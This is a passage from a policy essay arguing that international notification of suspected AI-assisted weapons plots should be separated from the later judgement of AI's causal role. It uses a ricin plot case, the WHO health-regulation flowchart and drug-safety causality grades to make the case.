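The duty to notify and the label could use different tests. A government could notify on early signs of AI use and decide on the label once investigators know whether the AI made a difference, just as it can warn another state about a plot before checking which AI system the plotter used. A single test makes this difficult, because a test loose enough for an early warning proves little about cause, and investigators may need months to apply one strict enough to establish cause.

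### Eight gates, with the causal question first

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version of the escalation framework that they stress-tested. An assessor takes an incident through eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
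4. Is it part of a broader pattern?
5. Has it caused severe harm of a recognised kind?
6. Does stopping its spread require international coordination?
7. Does it have irreversible consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other AI systems may share?

The assessor ends with one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, "alert" means passing on information or offering support, and "discard" means no international action.

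At the causation gate, the assessor first says whether AI was present in the causal chain, then rates their confidence as high, medium or low. If the answer is yes, the incident moves on at any level of confidence, although a low rating also starts further investigation. If the answer is no, the process ends if confidence is high or medium. If confidence in a no is low because the evidence is incomplete or disputed, the incident is "provisionally retained" while investigators try to resolve the doubt.

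The wording of this gate, "present in the causal chain," sounds almost as loose as the any-use standard, but Gomez and colleagues describe a but-for question as its core when they discuss their test results. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot's role and still give different answers, because one applied the wording and the other applied the but-for question.

At the third gate, the assessor asks whether anyone has received expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A yes means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. A developer's loss of control over its system also triggers immediate escalation, as does the theft of a dangerous model's parameters unless someone has confirmed that the theft is contained. Gomez and Machado (2026) explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international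 response?* that such cases leave little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the AI to the harm.

### Why the ricin plot never reached the weapons trigger

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They discarded the Gujarat ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and because the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. The plot failed at the causation gate, so they never reached the weapons question.

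They also tried a variant in which investigators had confirmed that AI helped with ricin production. That one change took the case past the causation gate and straight from the lowest outcome to the highest, "escalate".

The "discard" result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own rule for uncertain cases. They list the accused's ChatGPT history and the chatbot's answers as missing data, held by Indian investigators and OpenAI. If the main evidence may exist but outsiders haven't seen it, an assessor should have low confidence that AI played no part, and the rule would keep the case open. The researchers seem to have noticed the problem, because they ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Their flowchart has no such outcome, which may be why the case was discarded while still unresolved.

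The accused's prior knowledge doesn't determine whether an event passes the causation gate either, because even a toxicologist can use a chatbot at every step. His training affects how much the chatbot added and whether he could have managed without it, which are questions for the label.

Suppose police confirmed that a chatbot had helped a plotter, but only as much as a good textbook would have. The case would pass the causation gate but fail the "expert-level" requirement. If the police had stopped the plot before it caused any harm, the case would probably be discarded. It might not be considered again at the near-miss gate, because Gomez and colleagues leave weapons cases to the weapons trigger.

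The order of the causation gate and the weapons trigger matters only when an answer is unknown. If both answers are known, the order makes no difference, because an incident needs a yes to both. But if the causation gate comes first, an assessor who treats "unknown" as "no" there drops the incident before anyone has considered the weapon.

Swapping the two gates would not fix this by itself. The weapons trigger concerns help from AI, so investigators who don't know whether the plotter used AI can't apply it either. They need to start with a question about the weapon or the plot, and they need a way to keep a case open while AI's role is unknown.

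Gomez and colleagues give a good argument for this change. They justify early escalation in weapons cases partly because it is hard to establish afterwards what AI contributed, and because police and intelligence services hold the evidence. For the same reasons, governments shouldn't require a causal finding before sending a warning. The researchers also suggest studying whether the evidence needed for escalation should vary with the type of risk, so that weaker evidence would be enough where the harm could spread or be irreversible.

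### How health officials report an unknown cause

Governments already notify one another of disease outbreaks without first establishing the cause. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, each state must assess health events on its territory using a flowchart in Annex 2. The state then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that qualifies.

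Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always qualify. For other events of potential international concern, officials ask four questions, and two yeses are enough:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Officials don't have to say what caused the event or whether it was deliberate. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), expressly covers events of "unknown causes or sources". An unknown source makes notification more likely, because the annex lists it as an example of what makes an event unusual. In the ricin test, an unknown causal role for AI had the opposite effect.

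The Regulations also provide for cases that don't yet qualify. Under Annex 2, officials should reassess them when more information arrives. Under Article 8, a state with too little information to complete the flowchart should keep WHO informed and consult it. Before the 2024 amendments, which took effect for most states in September 2025, the article used only the word "may". These provisions are close to the "hold" status that Gomez and colleagues thought their framework might lack.

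Notification and the final finding use different tests. A state notifies WHO of an event that *may* constitute an international emergency, without having to prove that it does. WHO's Director-General decides separately, under Article 12, whether the event is an emergency, after consulting the state and considering expert advice. Meanwhile, the state must keep sending details such as laboratory results and the source of the risk.

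The ricin plot would probably not have required notification under Annex 2, because it met only one of the four criteria. It was unusual, but nobody fell ill, ricin poisoning does not spread from person to person, and there was little reason to restrict travel or trade. Governments would therefore need a separate duty to report such plots. If they want a reporting channel for AI cases rather than for poisons in general, they would also need to ask something about AI at the start, though that question can be much easier to answer than a causal one.

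### Grades for a suspected cause

Drug-safety assessors often have to judge from incomplete records whether a drug caused a reaction. Many use a scale developed by WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has four grades for how likely the drug is to be the cause and two categories for cases they cannot grade. The middle column summarises the scale, and the last column adapts it to AI.

| Grade | Suspected drug reaction | Event that may have depended on AI |
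|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it eased convincingly when the patient stopped the drug | Records show that the plotter was stuck, the AI solved the problem, and he had no other way forward |
| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely | His other sources would probably not have been enough |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the reaction | AI helped, but a handler, a book or a search could explain his progress |
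| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | He already had the information, or used the AI too late for it to matter |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them | Police are still analysing devices or waiting for a company's logs |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it | The records are gone, or whoever holds them refuses to share them |

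The two ungraded categories are useful because they distinguish a phone that police have not finished examining from one that the plotter wiped. Other governments should expect an update while the examination is unfinished. If the phone was wiped, they should not wait for one or treat the missing evidence as a finding that AI was irrelevant.

A doctor can stop a drug and see whether the patient recovers, but investigators can't rerun a plot without the chatbot. Occasionally, events provide a rough substitute. If a company banned a plotter's account and he then made no progress for two months, that would suggest he had depended on the chatbot, although the ban might also have frightened him into stopping.

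The grades show how sure assessors are that AI was a cause, not how much it helped. An assessor could be certain that a chatbot answered one trivial question but think the event probably didn't depend on the answer. The three confidence levels used by Gomez and colleagues have the same limit, so a record also needs to describe the help AI gave.

### A combined scheme

These parts could form a three-step scheme:

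1. **Notify on weapon-specific use.** A government notifies the other state within 24 hours of finding credible evidence that someone responsible used AI to choose, obtain, make or release the agent. If it has devices to examine but doesn't yet know whether they contain such evidence, it sends a shorter consultation message, as under Article 8.
2. **Record the type of contribution.** Investigators note whether the AI refused, repeated published information, selected or corrected information, designed something new, or carried out a task itself. They can record several types, or "unknown".
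3. **Grade the finding.** Assessors choose one of the six entries in the table for the claim that the event would not have happened without AI. The label applies only at "probable" or "certain", and assessors revise the grade when the evidence changes.

A government that prefers the substantial-uplift standard could instead apply the same grades to the claim that AI added more than the agreed amount to the baseline. The governments have to choose the claim beforehand. Otherwise "probable" could mean in one country that AI was probably necessary and in another that it probably helped.

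Separating the steps also solves the earlier problem with refusals. When an AI refuses a plotter's request, the government records "refused" and still sends a notification, because the request shows what the plotter wanted. The event isn't labeled AI-assisted unless some other use of AI mattered.

Early notification can also preserve the evidence that the label requires. If a government had to establish cause before notifying anyone, the developer's country might hear about the plot only after the company had deleted the log. If notified on the first day, that country could help the police make a preservation request in time.

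The scheme would produce more messages than a causal test but fewer than the any-use standard. In the earlier example of 200 hypothetical events, it would produce 40 to 60 notifications, plus any consultation messages. Governments could keep the number of consultation messages manageable by limiting them to agents on an agreed list, much as Annex 2 names four diseases that always require notification.

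### The ricin plot under the scheme

Indian officials cited Saiyed's "AI searches" as a sign that he was trying to make ricin, which suggests that they considered the searches weapon-specific. If so, India would have had to send a notification within 24 hours of finding them. If police had seized his phone but not yet examined it, India would have sent a consultation message instead. In either message, India could have said that police had stopped a suspected ricin plot, that nobody was hurt, and that the effect of any AI use was unknown.

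The type of contribution would also be "unknown" for now. India shouldn't copy the vendor's claim about ChatGPT into an official record without checking it against the phone.

The grade would start as "conditional". After the forensic reports in December, India would have updated the description of the product but not the grade, because traces of ricin can't be used to tell where he learned to make it. The charges in May 2026 wouldn't have changed the grade either, since officials were still analysing digital evidence.

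The next grade depends on what is on the phone. If the chatbot only repeated what the handler had already sent, the grade should become "unlikely". If the chatbot and the handler gave Saiyed the same help at about the same time, "possible" fits better. The grade could rise to "probable" if messages showed that the chatbot solved a problem the handler couldn't. If Saiyed deleted the chats and no copy survives, the entry should be "unassessable". If a court accepts the castor-oil story, India should withdraw the record.

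Weapon-specific use alone would not justify the label, because the earlier illustrative figure of at most 36% falls within "possible". But the other state would have known about the case from the start, whereas an assessor who discarded it in April 2026 would have had no reason to look at it again.

### Would a provisional grade stick?

People may remember the first report and miss the correction. A headline writer could easily turn "possible" into "AI-assisted", and a later change to "unlikely" might get no coverage. The vendor's unverified sentence about ChatGPT has already spread this way.

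Governments can reduce the risk by keeping notifications and provisional grades confidential. There is a precedent in Article 11 of the health rules, which generally stops WHO from sharing a state's notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. After sharing the information, WHO may also inform the public if other reports of the event are already circulating and people need an authoritative account. Governments could use a similar exception to correct a leak.

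Confidentiality works less well between rivals, because the state that receives the notification may want to publicise it. A notification worded "AI use under examination" would give a rival less to quote than one worded "provisionally AI-assisted". Each provisional grade could also have an expiry date, after which officials must either renew it with reasons or change it to "unassessable".

### Would states stop after the notification?

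A government might send the first message and never finish the assessment. The investigation costs money, the result might embarrass the government, and the developer's own government may be happy to see the matter dropped. After a few years, most entries might still be marked "conditional".

Experience with the health rules suggests that better forms won't fully solve this. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, researchers who evaluated the annex concluded that it was unlikely to be what prevented notification. They pointed to problems within countries, including weak surveillance, poor flow of information and political worries about travel and trade restrictions. A government that fears blame for an AI-related plot might not send even the first message, for similar reasons.

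Deadlines would help with the unfinished cases. A state could be required to send an update every 90 days, and the other state could ask which evidence was still missing. If a company or a foreign government has refused to provide a log, the record should include the refusal. Recording refusals would put some pressure on whoever holds the evidence, though neither state could force the other to comply.

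Even an unfinished case would have some value, because the other government would know about the plot and could warn the developer, which could then check its model for the same weakness. Under a single causal test, a government that never finished its assessment would never have notified the other government.

### Would two tests create more disputes?

Using different tests would create slightly more to dispute. In the earlier illustration, the seven judgements for the but-for standard already include the three about use, so splitting the decision adds no new ones. Choosing a grade adds an eighth, which lowers the chance of full agreement from 48% to 43%.

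But the teams can reach a useful shared finding without agreeing on everything. Using the same invented 90% chance of agreeing on each judgement, they have a 73% chance of agreeing on all three judgements about use. So in about 30% of cases, they would agree that someone used AI for the weapon but disagree about the label. With a single but-for test, those cases would end without any shared finding.

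The calculation also leaves out strategy. If a developer's state expects to lose the argument over the label, it may contest the notification to stop the process early. Governments could reduce this incentive by agreeing that accepting a notification concedes nothing about cause. New York's law similarly protects large developers that report incidents.
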